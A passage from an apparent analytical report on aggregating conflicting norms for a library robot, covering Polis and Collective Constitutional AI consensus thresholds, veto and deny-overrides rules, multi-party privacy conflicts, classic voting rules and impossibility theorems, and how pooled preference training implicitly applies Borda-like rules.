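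Missing votes make this worse. The researchers hid part of the French data and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full data. Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half of the votes were visible. When they also imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, its ranking at low visibility was negatively correlated with the full-data ranking. In half of the public Polis datasets they examined, participants had cast no more than 15.5% of the possible votes.

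Instead of relying on one set of groups, they use each of the other statements in turn to divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't. They measure how well the statement being scored does on both sides of each division, then average the results. One version adds up how often each pair of a statement's supporters disagree about everything else, so a statement scores well if it unites people who usually vote differently. Another averages approval rates using a parameter p, which moves the score between Remesh's minimum and overall approval. Both versions ranked Bayrou first and stayed fairly stable when votes were missing.

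The new scores count every statement equally as a dividing line, so someone who submits many statements about the same controversy makes that division count for more. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to empty or off-topic statements, which would require a moderator or a language model to identify them. The method also needs votes on many statements, so the library couldn't use it for the greeting question alone.

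### Collective Constitutional AI

Polis's score has already helped to choose norms for an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other.

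The researchers used the group-aware score to protect smaller groups from the "tyranny of the majority". The average statement scored 0.64 and the median was 0.70. To choose a threshold, they counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic was already using, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723.

With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in both, or at least 72% in one if everyone in the other agrees. More than half of the statements scored lower, including many that most people in both groups probably supported. The researchers chose this threshold so that the public constitution would contain about as many ideas as Anthropic's own, because they were keeping the same training method and thought it was more likely to work with a constitution of a familiar length. If Anthropic's constitution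 had contained only 60 ideas, the threshold would have been higher.

The votes were also sparse. Even if every vote had been on one of the 275 remaining statements, participants would have cast only about 14% of the possible votes, which is in the range where Blair and colleagues found Polis's rankings unreliable. Each statement would have had about 140 votes, with perhaps 50 from the smaller group, so an agreement rate of 85% in that group could be off by ten percentage points. Errors of this size could easily have moved some statements across the cut-off, which was close to the median.

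After merging similar statements, the researchers had a constitution of 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is encouraging for public input in general, but it doesn't show that the group-aware score was a good way to select principles, because Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on principles chosen by another rule. They also didn't directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper about writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles.

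*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The software detected two opinion groups in a sample of a thousand Americans. The smaller group, about a third of the participants, could block any principle that fewer than 72% of its members supported. Minorities that the software did not detect as separate groups had no such power. If a tenth of each group rejected a principle and 95% of the others accepted it, the score would be about 0.73 and the principle would pass.

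### Thresholds inside datasets

Dataset builders also use consensus thresholds, often to check quality rather than to choose norms. *RobotEQ-Video*, which tests how well AI models judge a robot's behaviour in short videos, applies two. The researchers first screened annotators on 20 samples and removed those with below-average agreement, which left eight people. Four of the eight, chosen at random, then judged each video, and the researchers labelled an action "proper" or "improper" only if agreement was strong.

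A cut-off at the average always removes at least one candidate unless they all have the same score, even when they agree closely. If most candidates matched the others on 19 of the 20 samples and one matched on 18, that one would be removed. An annotator with the students' views could be removed even if they agreed with everyone else about most robot behaviour.

The second filter removes contested norms, though not consistently. Suppose 70 of the library's 100 respondents think a greeting is appropriate, and a team of four drawn at random from the 100 judges it. Whether the filter removes the norm depends on what counts as strong agreement.

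| Agreement required | Labelled proper | Labelled improper | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 4 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| All 4 | 23% | 1% | 76% |

The greeting is therefore either left out of the dataset or given a label that looks as settled as the one for pushing someone down the stairs. If the first filter had already removed people with the students' views, the greeting would always be labeled "proper".

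The paper reports that most annotators closely match the final labels and treats this as evidence that the annotation is reliable. But we should expect high accuracy even if the wider population is split, because the annotators had passed a test of agreement with each other, voted on the labels they were scored against, and did not have to match a label on actions that divided them.

The scoring still reflects some of the disagreement. Besides comparing models with the majority label, the benchmark measures how often a model agrees with the individual annotators, and one of its scores gives partial credit for choosing a minority answer. If three annotators chose one answer and the fourth chose the other, a model that gave the fourth annotator's answer would get a third of a point. But this scoring covers only actions that passed the agreement filter, so a model's score is weak evidence of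 how it would handle an evenly divided question.

The labels also lose the distinction between what a robot may do and what it should do. The annotators judged whether an action was appropriate, but the models are told to choose between "should do" and "should not do". In the library, 70 people would call the greeting appropriate, but only 55 would say that the robot should give it. A designer who used such labels as norms would turn a permission into an instruction, and the robot would greet students every time the door opened.

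## Adopting the most restrictive norm

Under the most restrictive rule, the library adopts the lowest strength that anyone reported for each behaviour and treats anything below zero as a prohibition. A single objection is therefore enough to prohibit a behaviour, whereas a consensus threshold leaves the robot to its default when people disagree too much. The lowest report on greeting is the students' -3, so the robot must not greet anyone aloud.

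One student would have been enough to prohibit greeting. If the other 29 changed their reports to 0, the lowest would still be -3. Weighting the reports makes no difference, as long as nobody's weight is zero. As a quota rule, this requires one supporter for "must not greet" and all 100 for "may greet", so one of them always passes and the robot never needs its default.

The rule guarantees that the robot never does anything a respondent reported as forbidden, but it doesn't help anyone who missed the survey or who objects to something the questionnaire left out. It also protects only people who want the robot to refrain from acting. If 99 respondents said the robot must warn visitors about a wet floor and one said a warning was optional, the rule would follow that one respondent and make the warning optional.

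The rule is a poor way to estimate a norm that already exists. Suppose greetings are fine, and each respondent has a 1% chance of ticking "must not" by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 63% with 100 respondents and above 99.99% with 1,000, so collecting more reports makes the rule more likely to give the wrong answer. The rule makes more sense on the claims reading, where an objection can be a reason to hold back even if nobody else shares it.

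### Deny-overrides in access control

Software that controls access to files has to settle similar conflicts. In a hospital, one policy might let doctors open patients' records while another denies access to staff from other wards. XACML 3.0 (OASIS, 2013), a standard language for writing such policies, has an algorithm called deny-overrides, which returns "Deny" if any policy does.

XACML offers other algorithms, and the policy author chooses among them. The table applies them to the library, with one policy per group. The students' policy denies greetings and the other two permit them.

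| Algorithm | How it combines policies | Result for the greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One denial is enough to deny | Silent |
| Permit-overrides | One permission is enough to permit | May greet |
| First-applicable | The first policy on the list that covers the request decides | Depends on which group comes first |
| Only-one-applicable | Works only if exactly one policy covers the request | Error |
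| Deny-unless-permit | Permits if any policy permits, otherwise denies | May greet |
| Permit-unless-deny | Denies if any policy denies, otherwise permits | Silent |

When no policy covers a request, permit-unless-deny allows it, while deny-overrides returns "not applicable" and leaves the decision to some other part of the system. Deny-overrides also skips policies that don't cover the request, but it won't return "Permit" if the system failed to evaluate a policy that might have denied the request. A library could copy this distinction by treating a staff member's blank answer to the greeting question as no objection and an unreadable answer as a possible objection.

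The algorithm stops at the first denial it finds, so it doesn't count the denials or collect the reasons for them. A robot that worked this way could tell a visitor that someone had forbidden greetings, but not how many people had.

### Photos of several people

Social media is a closer parallel to the library, because the conflicting rules come from different people. If Alice uploads a photo of herself and Bob, most sites let only Alice decide who sees it, even if Bob finds it embarrassing. Researchers call this a multi-party privacy conflict.

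Thomas, Grier and Nicol, in *unFriendly* (2010), examined about 83,000 Facebook profiles and found that friends' public pages leaked, on average, more than 80 references to each private profile, such as entries in friend lists and old messages. For people with more than 50 such references, a program that used the exposed friendships guessed their religious views correctly 84% of the time, compared with 75% for always guessing the most common answer. Each reference seems trivial, but they add up, and the same may be true of greetings, since a student by the door hears one every minute.

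Thomas and colleagues resolved privacy conflicts with the most restrictive rule, which they built into two prototype applications. An item is visible only to people accepted by everyone it mentions, and the software hides references to anyone who hasn't chosen a setting. The drawback is that the audience shrinks as an item involves more people, and without mutual friends it tends towards nobody. Thomas and colleagues argue that this follows from satisfying everyone's privacy without bias, because any larger audience would go against someone's wishes. Most of the conflicts they found involved only two people, but a library has hundreds of visitors, and a robot that treated everyone who skipped the survey as an objector could do almost nothing.

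The rule is less drastic for behaviours that come in degrees. *Privacy-driven Access Control in Social Networks by Means of Automatic Semantic Annotation* (2016) describes a system that can show different readers more or less of a message. If the message's author and someone it mentions set different access levels for the same reader, the system applies the stricter one. Similarly, a library robot could greet people at the loudest volume everyone accepts, which might be a murmur instead of silence.

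### What people accept

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, tested whether people would settle these conflicts by veto. Fifty volunteers each looked at ten photos, imagined being one of the people shown and chose who should see the photo. The researchers then told them that others in the photo disagreed with them about one viewer, and asked whether they would give way. Such and Criado compared the 500 answers with four rules: the uploader decides, the majority decides, any objector can veto, and their own new mechanism.

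The veto matched people's choices more often than the majority rule or the uploader's choice did. This fits earlier findings that people don't want to harm their friends and usually listen to their objections. But the new mechanism matched people's choices better still. The veto was too restrictive, since someone who would rather not share a photo may not mind very much. In the researchers' example, Alice and Bob pose in front of a monument, and Bob's settings exclude Charlie, who is Alice's friend but only a distant acquaintance of Bob's. Bob would probably agree to let Charlie see the photo, but a veto would needlessly stop Alice from sharing it with Charlie.

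The new mechanism estimates how much each person cares based on how narrow an audience they chose and how close they are to the disputed viewer. If nobody cares much, the majority decides. If only one side has people who care, that side decides. If people on both sides care, the photo stays hidden.

In the library, the students care a lot and the day visitors only mildly, so the robot would stay silent, just as under the most restrictive rule. But if the students only mildly disliked greetings and blind visitors relied on them to find the front desk, the robot would greet people. If both groups felt strongly, the robot would still stay silent, so the mechanism overrides only weak objections.

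This is fairly weak evidence about robots, because the participants were conceding to imaginary people in imaginary disputes, and strangers sharing a real hall may concede less. *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media*, a later review by Such and Criado, notes that no user study of such tools had more than 50 participants. The first public dataset of conflicts came from *Photo privacy conflicts in social media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 496 people who had uploaded photos and 537 people with a stake in photos that others had uploaded.

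### When a duty meets a prohibition

Any duty can be reworded as a prohibition. "The robot must warn visitors about broken glass" means the same as "the robot must not leave visitors unwarned about broken glass". If one respondent reports this norm and another says that the robot must not speak, both reports are as strict as possible and the robot can't obey both. "Strictest" therefore has no clear meaning until someone decides which option counts as doing nothing and gives that option priority.

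In access control, refusing a request is the obvious way to do nothing. A robot may have no such option, because even standing still can violate a norm. If it stops in a doorway because one respondent said it must not move near children, it blocks the door, which another respondent forbade.

Giving priority to inaction can also be dangerous. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulations, the cleaning robot finds broken glass while a person is on the phone in another room. Under the weights they chose for its norms, the penalty would be more than 5,000 points for ignoring the glass, 200 for vacuuming it, because the glass damages the robot, and about 104 for interrupting the call to warn the person, so the robot interrupts. Only about 4 of the 104 points are for the interruption, and the rest are for leaving the glass on the floor afterwards. If the robot gave priority to inaction, it would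 stay silent and the person could walk into the glass.

The library could make exceptions for emergencies in advance, much as Olson and Forbus gave their norm learner fixed moral prohibitions. But whoever wrote the exceptions would overrule the strictest report.

### How prohibitions accumulate

A single veto may be reasonable, but the robot tends to lose more behaviours as more groups gain a veto. Suppose 20 groups use the library and each has a 5% chance of forbidding any given behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that no group forbids it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the rule bans it 64% of the time. If the library is considering 30 behaviours, the robot loses about 19 on average, and only one group objects to about 11 of those. Requiring objections from two groups would cut the share of banned behaviours to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to 8%.

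These figures also depend on how much the groups' objections overlap. The rule would ban only 5% of behaviours if every group objected to the same 5%, but it would ban everything if each group objected to a different 5%.

In that last case, the rule can produce a norm set that everyone dislikes. Suppose 20 groups each mildly object to a different one of 20 behaviours and value the other 19. The robot does none of them, because every behaviour has an objector. Each group avoids one small annoyance but loses 19 things it wanted, so all 20 groups would prefer a robot that did everything. The rule therefore respects unanimity on each behaviour but not on the norm set as a whole.

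Adding respondents can also make the norms stricter but never looser, because the robot follows the lowest report. A prohibition therefore ends only when its supporters change their minds or the library stops counting them. If the library kept old answers, the robot would still obey people who stopped visiting years ago.

### Overstated objections

On the strength scale, nobody gains by misreporting under this rule if everyone wants the norm to be as close as possible to their own view. The person with the lowest view already has what they want, and nobody else can raise the result. The rule is one of Moulin's median rules, with all 99 fixed points at -3.

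But people care about what the robot does, and it either greets them or doesn't. A staff member might think greeting is optional but slightly prefer a quiet hall. Reporting 0 honestly would leave the decision to others, so they can falsely report -3 to guarantee that the robot stays silent. Day visitors can't cancel this out by exaggerating their support, as they can under the mean, because a +3 has no more effect than a +1 under this rule.

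A group can also use its veto to bargain. For example, the day visitors aren't affected when the robot shows students which desks are free, but they could threaten to forbid it unless the students accept the greeting.

Such and Criado's mechanism discourages exaggeration more than a survey does, because it infers how much people care from their settings. To make a photo seem more sensitive, someone would have to choose a narrower audience, and might then be unable to share it with people they had wanted to include. Survey respondents take no such risk by ticking -3 instead of 0.

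### The case for caution

The rule favours the strictest group, however small, and anyone who wants the robot to do less. It also favours newcomers, whose new objections can overturn a norm that everyone else has accepted for years. People who depend on the robot lose the most, because a ban applies however much it harms them. If three of the day visitors are blind and use the greeting to find the front desk, they might report +3, but the robot would still be silent.

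A good argument for the rule is that one side often loses more than the other. A student who can't concentrate loses more than a visitor who misses a hello. But the difference has to be very large to justify letting one person decide. If one person objects to a greeting and 99 support it, adding up the gains and losses favors silence only if the objector would lose more than 99 times as much as each supporter would gain. A difference that large is plausible for filming people in the reading room, but not for saying good morning.

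Caution also makes sense when nobody knows why people object. Someone who reports a "must not" may find sudden voices painful, so the library can reasonably keep the robot silent until it learns the reason. This supports only a temporary ban, though, and the case for it gets weaker as the library learns more.

Another argument is that silence is easier to reverse. This is convincing for photos, because deleting one may not remove it immediately. Such and Criado's review cites measurements in which deleted photos stayed available at their web addresses for periods ranging from three days on Instagram to more than 30 on MySpace and Tumblr, and other people may have copied them by then. Greetings are also easy to reverse, though, since the library can let the robot greet people for a week and stop if the students complain. For safety warnings, the argument supports speaking, because an unnecessary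 warning is over in seconds but a fall can cause permanent injury.

### Limiting the veto

The library could limit each veto to what the robot does to the person who objects. Some photo-sharing systems limit vetoes in a similar way by blurring the face of anyone who hasn't agreed to let a particular viewer see them, so nobody can block the whole picture. In their review, Such and Criado suggest blurring as a fallback when the people in a photo can't agree, although it makes the photo less useful and viewers may still recognise the person.

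A library robot could similarly skip anyone who had opted out. This works for a wave, but students at their desks would also hear a greeting spoken to a day visitor. Serramia and colleagues describe a similar problem with a care robot in a nursing home's common room, where some residents like music and others want silence. They suggest that the robot decide according to who is in the room, which would at least limit the veto to people who can hear the music.

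Personal vetoes can conflict with unanimity even when it is clear what belongs to each person. Amartya Sen's 1970 paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* proves that no rule can meet three conditions at once: it works whatever people prefer, it never chooses an option if everyone prefers another available one, and it lets at least two people each decide some personal matter for themselves.

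For example, suppose Dana, a student, and Victor, a day visitor, arrive together and the robot has time to greet only one of them. Dana would prefer that it greet nobody, but she would rather it greeted her than Victor, because Victor would start a long, loud conversation with it. Victor likes greetings but thinks Dana looks lonely and needs a greeting more than he does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
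|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Greet nobody | Greet Dana | Greet Victor |
| Victor | Greet Dana | Greet Victor | Greet nobody |

The choice between greeting Dana and greeting nobody is Dana's personal matter, so the robot must not greet Dana. The choice between greeting Victor and greeting nobody is Victor's, so the robot must not stay silent. The only option left is greeting Victor, but both of them would prefer the robot to greet Dana, so there is a good objection to every option.

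The paradox arises because Dana and Victor each have preferences about the other's greeting. The library could avoid it by asking people only about their own greetings. The robot would then greet Victor and leave Dana alone. Both would prefer that it greet Dana instead, but Dana could still volunteer to take the greeting in Victor's place. An unlimited veto avoids the paradox by ignoring Victor's choice about his own greeting, since Dana's objection to all greetings would stop the robot from greeting anyone.

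Another way to limit vetoes is a harm test, which counts an objection only if the behaviour would harm the objector. Such and Criado's mechanism applies a similar principle. It keeps an item private if sharing it would be detrimental to anyone involved, shares it if nobody would suffer and sharing matters to someone, and otherwise follows the majority. In the library, students could object to the greeting because it breaks their concentration, but a visitor who merely finds talking machines silly couldn't block it. However, somebody has to judge what counts as harm, and the test gives objectors a reason to exaggerate mild irritations.

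The library could also limit how many vetoes each group gets. If each of 20 groups could block one of 30 behaviours, the robot would keep at least ten. Each group would have to choose the behaviour it minds most, so mild objections would matter much less. But if students and staff both hate the robot vacuuming at noon, each might save its veto in the hope that the other will use one, and the vacuuming could go ahead. A group could also gain a second veto by presenting itself as two.

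Researchers have tried a more flexible kind of rationing for photos, in which people earn play money by sharing information and bid for the privacy settings they want. Such and Criado object that bidding is hard to understand and that people who have saved a lot can decide alone. Serramia and colleagues mention a later design in which software agents bid for people. This would save people effort, but someone with enough play money could still silence the robot on their own.

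## Voting on complete norm sets

A student who wants to forbid the robot from greeting people aloud may not mind a nod, but a survey about spoken greetings alone won't show this. The library can find out by writing several complete norm sets, asking everyone to rank them and choosing a winner from the rankings. Each set is written to be consistent, so the winner can't contain the contradictions that can arise when people vote separately on linked norms. But rankings don't show how strongly people object. A student who can't work when the robot speaks and one who is only slightly annoyed may both rank the sets that allow spoken greetings last.

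Suppose the library's shortlist has three candidates, which differ only in whether the robot greets visitors aloud (G), just nods (N) or stays silent (S).

| Group | Respondents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day visitors | 55 | G | N | S |
| Students | 30 | S | N | G |
| Staff | 15 | N | S | G |

Two old ways of counting these ballots give different winners. Pairwise majority compares two candidates at a time. G beats both N and S by 55 to 45, while N beats S by 70 to 30. G is the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival, so the robot greets aloud. The Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a respondent ranks it above a rival. G gets 110 points, N gets 115 and S gets 75, so the robot nods.

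The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this kind of disagreement to an eighteenth-century argument between Borda and Condorcet. The Borda rule favours options that most people can tolerate. Only 15 people put the nod first, but nobody puts it last, while 45 put the greeting last. Pairwise majority favours the choice of a cohesive majority, here the day visitors, however low the others rank it.

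Halpern and Micha mention the classic complaint that Borda favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That is arguably a good thing in a shared entrance hall. But Borda doesn't reliably protect the students. If the staff had ranked the candidates as the students do, the greeting would win with 110 points to the nod's 100.

### The power of the candidate list

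Suppose someone adds a fourth candidate, G′, in which the robot gives the same greeting as in G but in a slightly flatter voice. Everyone ranks G′ just below G. With four candidates, a first place is now worth three points.

| Candidate | Points with three candidates | Points with G′ added |
|---|---|---|
| G (greet aloud) | 110 | 210 |
| N (nod only) | 115 | 160 |
| S (stay silent) | 75 | 120 |
| G′ (flatter greeting) | | 110 |

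The greeting now wins easily, although no one's ranking of the original three has changed. G gains a point on every ballot because every voter ranks it above its copy. N gains a point only from the 45 students and staff, because the day visitors prefer even a flat greeting to a nod. Adding a near-copy of the nod instead would increase N's lead over G from 5 points to 50.

Leaving out a candidate can also change the winner. If the library drops S, which finished last, G beats N by 55 to 45, so the nod won only because S was on the list. Under Borda, whoever writes the list can often determine the winner without changing any ballots, and may do so by accident. For example, a supplier whose software offers six styles of greeting and one nod has already biased the vote.

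Near-copies can also hurt the option they resemble. Under plurality rule, if 28 day visitors prefer G and 27 prefer G′, silence (S) wins with the students' 30 votes. Instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, avoids this. It first drops N, which has the fewest first places, and the staff's ballots go to S, which then has 45. It drops G′ next, and G wins with 55, as it would have without the copy. However, instant-runoff voting fails Conitzer and Sandholm's test for rules that estimate a hidden fact.

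The library could instead merge near-copies before the vote, but someone has to decide what counts as a near-copy. For example, a murmured "morning" could count as a quiet version of the greeting or a slightly louder version of the nod.

### When majorities form a cycle

Pairwise majority voting doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose the robot's neck motor whirrs, so the students prefer a quick hello to a nod. Their ranking becomes S, G, N, while the other groups keep theirs. If each group has one vote, the day visitors and students prefer G to N, the day visitors and staff prefer N to S, and the students and staff prefer S to G. Each option therefore loses to another, even though every group's ranking is consistent.

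If the library settles this by holding two votes in a row, the candidate that enters last always wins. If the first vote is between G and N, G wins and then loses to S. If the first vote is between N and S, N wins and then loses to G. A Borda count doesn't help, because all three candidates get three points.

Two other rules extend pairwise majority to such cases. Copeland's rule picks the candidate that beats the most rivals. On the original ballots, G beats two, N one and S none, so G wins. In the cycle, each candidate beats one, so all three tie. Copeland's rule is also sensitive to near-copies. If G′ joins the cycle, G beats N and G′, S beats G and G′, and N still beats only S. Adding the copy of the greeting therefore eliminates the nod and leaves the greeting tied with silence.

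Kemeny's rule chooses the complete ranking of the candidates with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a respondent orders a pair differently from the ranking. On the original ballots, that ranking is G, N, S, with 120 disagreements. Now suppose the groups in the cycle are 40 day visitors, 35 students and 25 staff. Then 75 people prefer G to N, 65 prefer N to S and 60 prefer S to G. Kemeny's rule again chooses G, N, S, which overrides only the smallest majority, so the robot greets aloud although 60 people would prefer silence. Distance-based merging resolves contradictory norms in much the same way.

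Kemeny's rule fits well when the groups' reports are treated as evidence of a true ranking, because under Condorcet's simple model of voter error, the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the most probable true one. But checking every ranking is feasible only for a short list of candidates. Three candidates have 6 possible rankings, ten have over 3.6 million and twenty have over two quintillion.

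A library that does not want to override any majority could draw the winner at random. Halpern and Micha describe maximal lotteries, which set the odds so that, on average, no other option or lottery wins more comparisons against them than it loses. In the 40, 35 and 25 example, the robot would stay silent with 50% probability, greet with 30% and nod with 20%. Silence is the most likely result because the only option that beats it, the nod, loses heavily to the greeting. If one candidate beats every rival, the lottery always picks it.

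### Two impossibility theorems

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble isn't confined to a few badly designed rules. The theorem, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* counts as part of the work behind Arrow's 1972 Nobel Prize, covers rules that turn a finite number of individual rankings into one collective ranking. If there are at least three options, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

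- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a coherent collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how each individual orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

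By the theorem, no method of ranking G, N and S in the library has all four properties. Pairwise majority fails the first because it gives no ranking when there is a cycle. Borda fails the third, because if six of the day visitors move N from second place to last, N drops from 115 points to 109 and G wins with 110, although nobody has changed their order of G and N. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules also fail the third property.

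The theorem applies only to rules that take rankings as input, so it doesn't cover rules that use strengths, such as the mean. It also doesn't exclude rules that work only on some profiles. From least to most noticeable, the candidates are S, N and G. If each person's preferences have a single peak on this line, majorities can't form a cycle, and with an odd number of people the median of their favourites beats every rival. The library's original rankings fit this pattern, but the rankings made after the motor began whirring didn't, because the students then put N last.

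Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a second theorem in the 1970s, about rules that always pick a single winner, without using chance, from any combination of rankings. If at least three options can win, and nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship. The library therefore can't choose among its three norm sets with a rule that isn't a dictatorship and is completely safe from misreporting, unless it uses chance or can rule out some rankings in advance. The median avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone's preferences have a single peak.

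The six day visitors who demoted the nod gained by lying if their real ranking is still G, N, S. The lie can backfire, because every false ballot gives a point to silence (S). If 36 or more day visitors try it, S gets at least 111 points and wins, which is the result they like least. Pairwise majority is safer on these ballots, since the other 45 people can't overturn 55 to 45 whatever they write. The theorem guarantees only that some profile exists in which somebody could gain by lying, so a rule may still be hard to manipulate in practice.

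Wojtowicz and colleagues found more usable rules by assuming that a person's benefit from an algorithm's behaviour is a weighted sum of that behaviour's features. The algorithm can then settle each choice by a separate vote between two options, or follow a person drawn at random, without giving anyone a reason to lie. But they also proved that a random draw can achieve almost none of the possible benefit in the worst case, when a few people care a great deal about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. The library's students and day visitors are a moderate version of that case.

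### Fitting a model to each voter

A machine may face thousands of situations that nobody has voted on. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed fitting a model to each person and letting the models vote on whatever options come up. Each Moral Machine model weighed 23 features of an accident, such as the number of people hit and whether they were crossing legally. Because a car in an emergency can't poll a million models, the method averages their weights into a single model.

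They compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda vote among the individual models across 3,000 sets of outcomes. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for Borda on this data, but these figures don't show that the models vote as the real people would, and each person had made only about 14 comparisons. In a test with artificial voters and ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per person found the correct Borda winner among five options 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons.

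The researchers also proved that nearly every common voting rule picks the same option when applied to the averaged model alone. This agreement is convenient, but it happens because the averaged model describes the whole population as having one taste plus random noise. In a library, it would replace the students and the day visitors with a single visitor of middling preferences, so the Borda and Condorcet methods would no longer disagree.

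*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the original experiment was meant to describe people's preferences, but the voting system used the same answers to automate decisions. People who play through dilemmas out of curiosity may not answer as they would if they knew they were setting a rule. A later application at the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue avoided this problem by asking a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees how to allocate donated food. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

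Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging weights can leave a minority with less than its share of decisions. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative, the angular mean, that still gives a single set of weights. It treats each person's weights as a direction and chooses the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the others. If 70% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 30% want, the ordinary average follows the majority completely. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority's direction and 126 degrees from the minority's, so it agrees with the minority on 30% of comparisons. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean agrees with every group of like-minded people on at least the group's population share of comparisons, as long as the options' features are spread evenly in all directions.

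On real data about car accidents, kidney allocation and food donations, the angular mean made almost no difference because people's weights were fairly similar. Keeping only the two features that divided people most created more disagreement. In the kidney data, with 404 people, the worst-served person then agreed with under 0.1% of the average's orderings, about 0.8% of the angular mean's and about 2.7% of Borda's. These percentages are all tiny because one person's proportional share is only about 0.25%. The guarantee therefore helps a bloc like the students but does little for someone with unique views.

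Other researchers keep the individual models and hold a vote. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits a small model to each member of a jury. These models rank several answers from a language model, and a voting rule picks one. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, which would otherwise split the votes of like-minded jurors. In a trial with simulated jurors from different centuries, both the jury's make-up and the voting rule could substantially change which answer won. Because the vote is a separate step, a library using such a system could at least see which rule it had chosen.

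Models can predict individual votes accurately and still get the overall result wrong. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) tested models that fill in missing votes on consultation platforms, using four consultations with over 90,000 participants and a million votes. Models that predicted individual votes with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of support. When the margin is as narrow as 115 to 110, a few errors in the same direction can change the winner.

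### What one score learns from pooled comparisons

Many learning systems pool everyone's comparisons and fit one score for each option, without fitting individual models first. This is the usual way to train language models on human feedback. A robot trained on pooled comparisons of its behaviour would be using the voting rule implicit in the pooling.

The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each option a score r and assumes that a randomly chosen person prefers option a to option b with probability

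1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Training adjusts the scores to fit the pooled answers. Halpern and Micha show why the result ranks options as Borda does, assuming unlimited data and a separate score for every option. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn rival must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank options by their actual average win rates, which are their Borda scores on another scale.

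In the library, the greeting (G) wins 55% of comparisons with the nod (N) and 55% with S, for a total of 1.10. The totals for N and S are 1.15 and 0.75. Each total equals the option's Borda points divided by the 100 respondents. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for N, -0.07 for G and -0.55 for S. Three scores can't reproduce all three percentages, so the model predicts that 48% of people prefer G to N, although 55% do, which reverses the majority's preference.

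Some developers first discard the minority's answers on each pair as noise and keep only the majority's answer. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, with G winning both of its comparisons, N winning one and S winning none. This seemingly routine data cleaning changes the voting rule, and the robot greets aloud instead of nodding.

The choice of comparisons also affects the result, as the list of candidates does in a vote. If silence appeared half as often in the training data as each of the other options, G's average win rate would be 53% and N's 52%, counting a comparison of an option with itself as a tie, so the greeting would come first. Adding near-copies of an option has a similar effect, and a system that generates its own options can produce many of them.

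Halpern and Micha describe a repair that weights each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closest to it, so near-copies share one option's weight. The weights depend on how someone chooses to measure closeness. The repair also assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-copies, which fails in the library example because everyone prefers G to G′. Even if G and G′ shared one option's weight, G would still finish ahead of the nod.

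Pooled comparisons also lose information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Halpern and Micha explain that two populations can give the same percentages on every pair and still differ in which option benefits people most overall. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) bounds how much total value Borda's and Copeland's rules can lose. If each person values every option between 0 and 1, the best option's total value is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) times that of either rule's winner, where β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. At β = 5, someone who values two options at 1 and 0 picks the better one over 99% of the time, and the limit is about 5.

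This is a worst case, but it gives no strong reason to prefer either rule. Asking each person for more comparisons may help more than changing the rule. Halpern and Micha report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, while one is not. The library would have to record which answers came from the same person, information that is lost when answers are pooled.

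### Scores that break unanimity

The equivalence with Borda no longer holds when options don't have separate scores. In practice, a learner calculates scores from features so that it can score options it has never seen. Suppose its only feature is how noticeable the robot is, with 0 for silence, 1 for a nod and 2 for a greeting. If the score is the feature multiplied by one weight, the learner can rank the options greeting, nod, silence or the reverse, but can never put the nod first. When fitted to the library's comparisons, it gives the feature a positive weight and puts the greeting first, whereas Borda puts the nod first.

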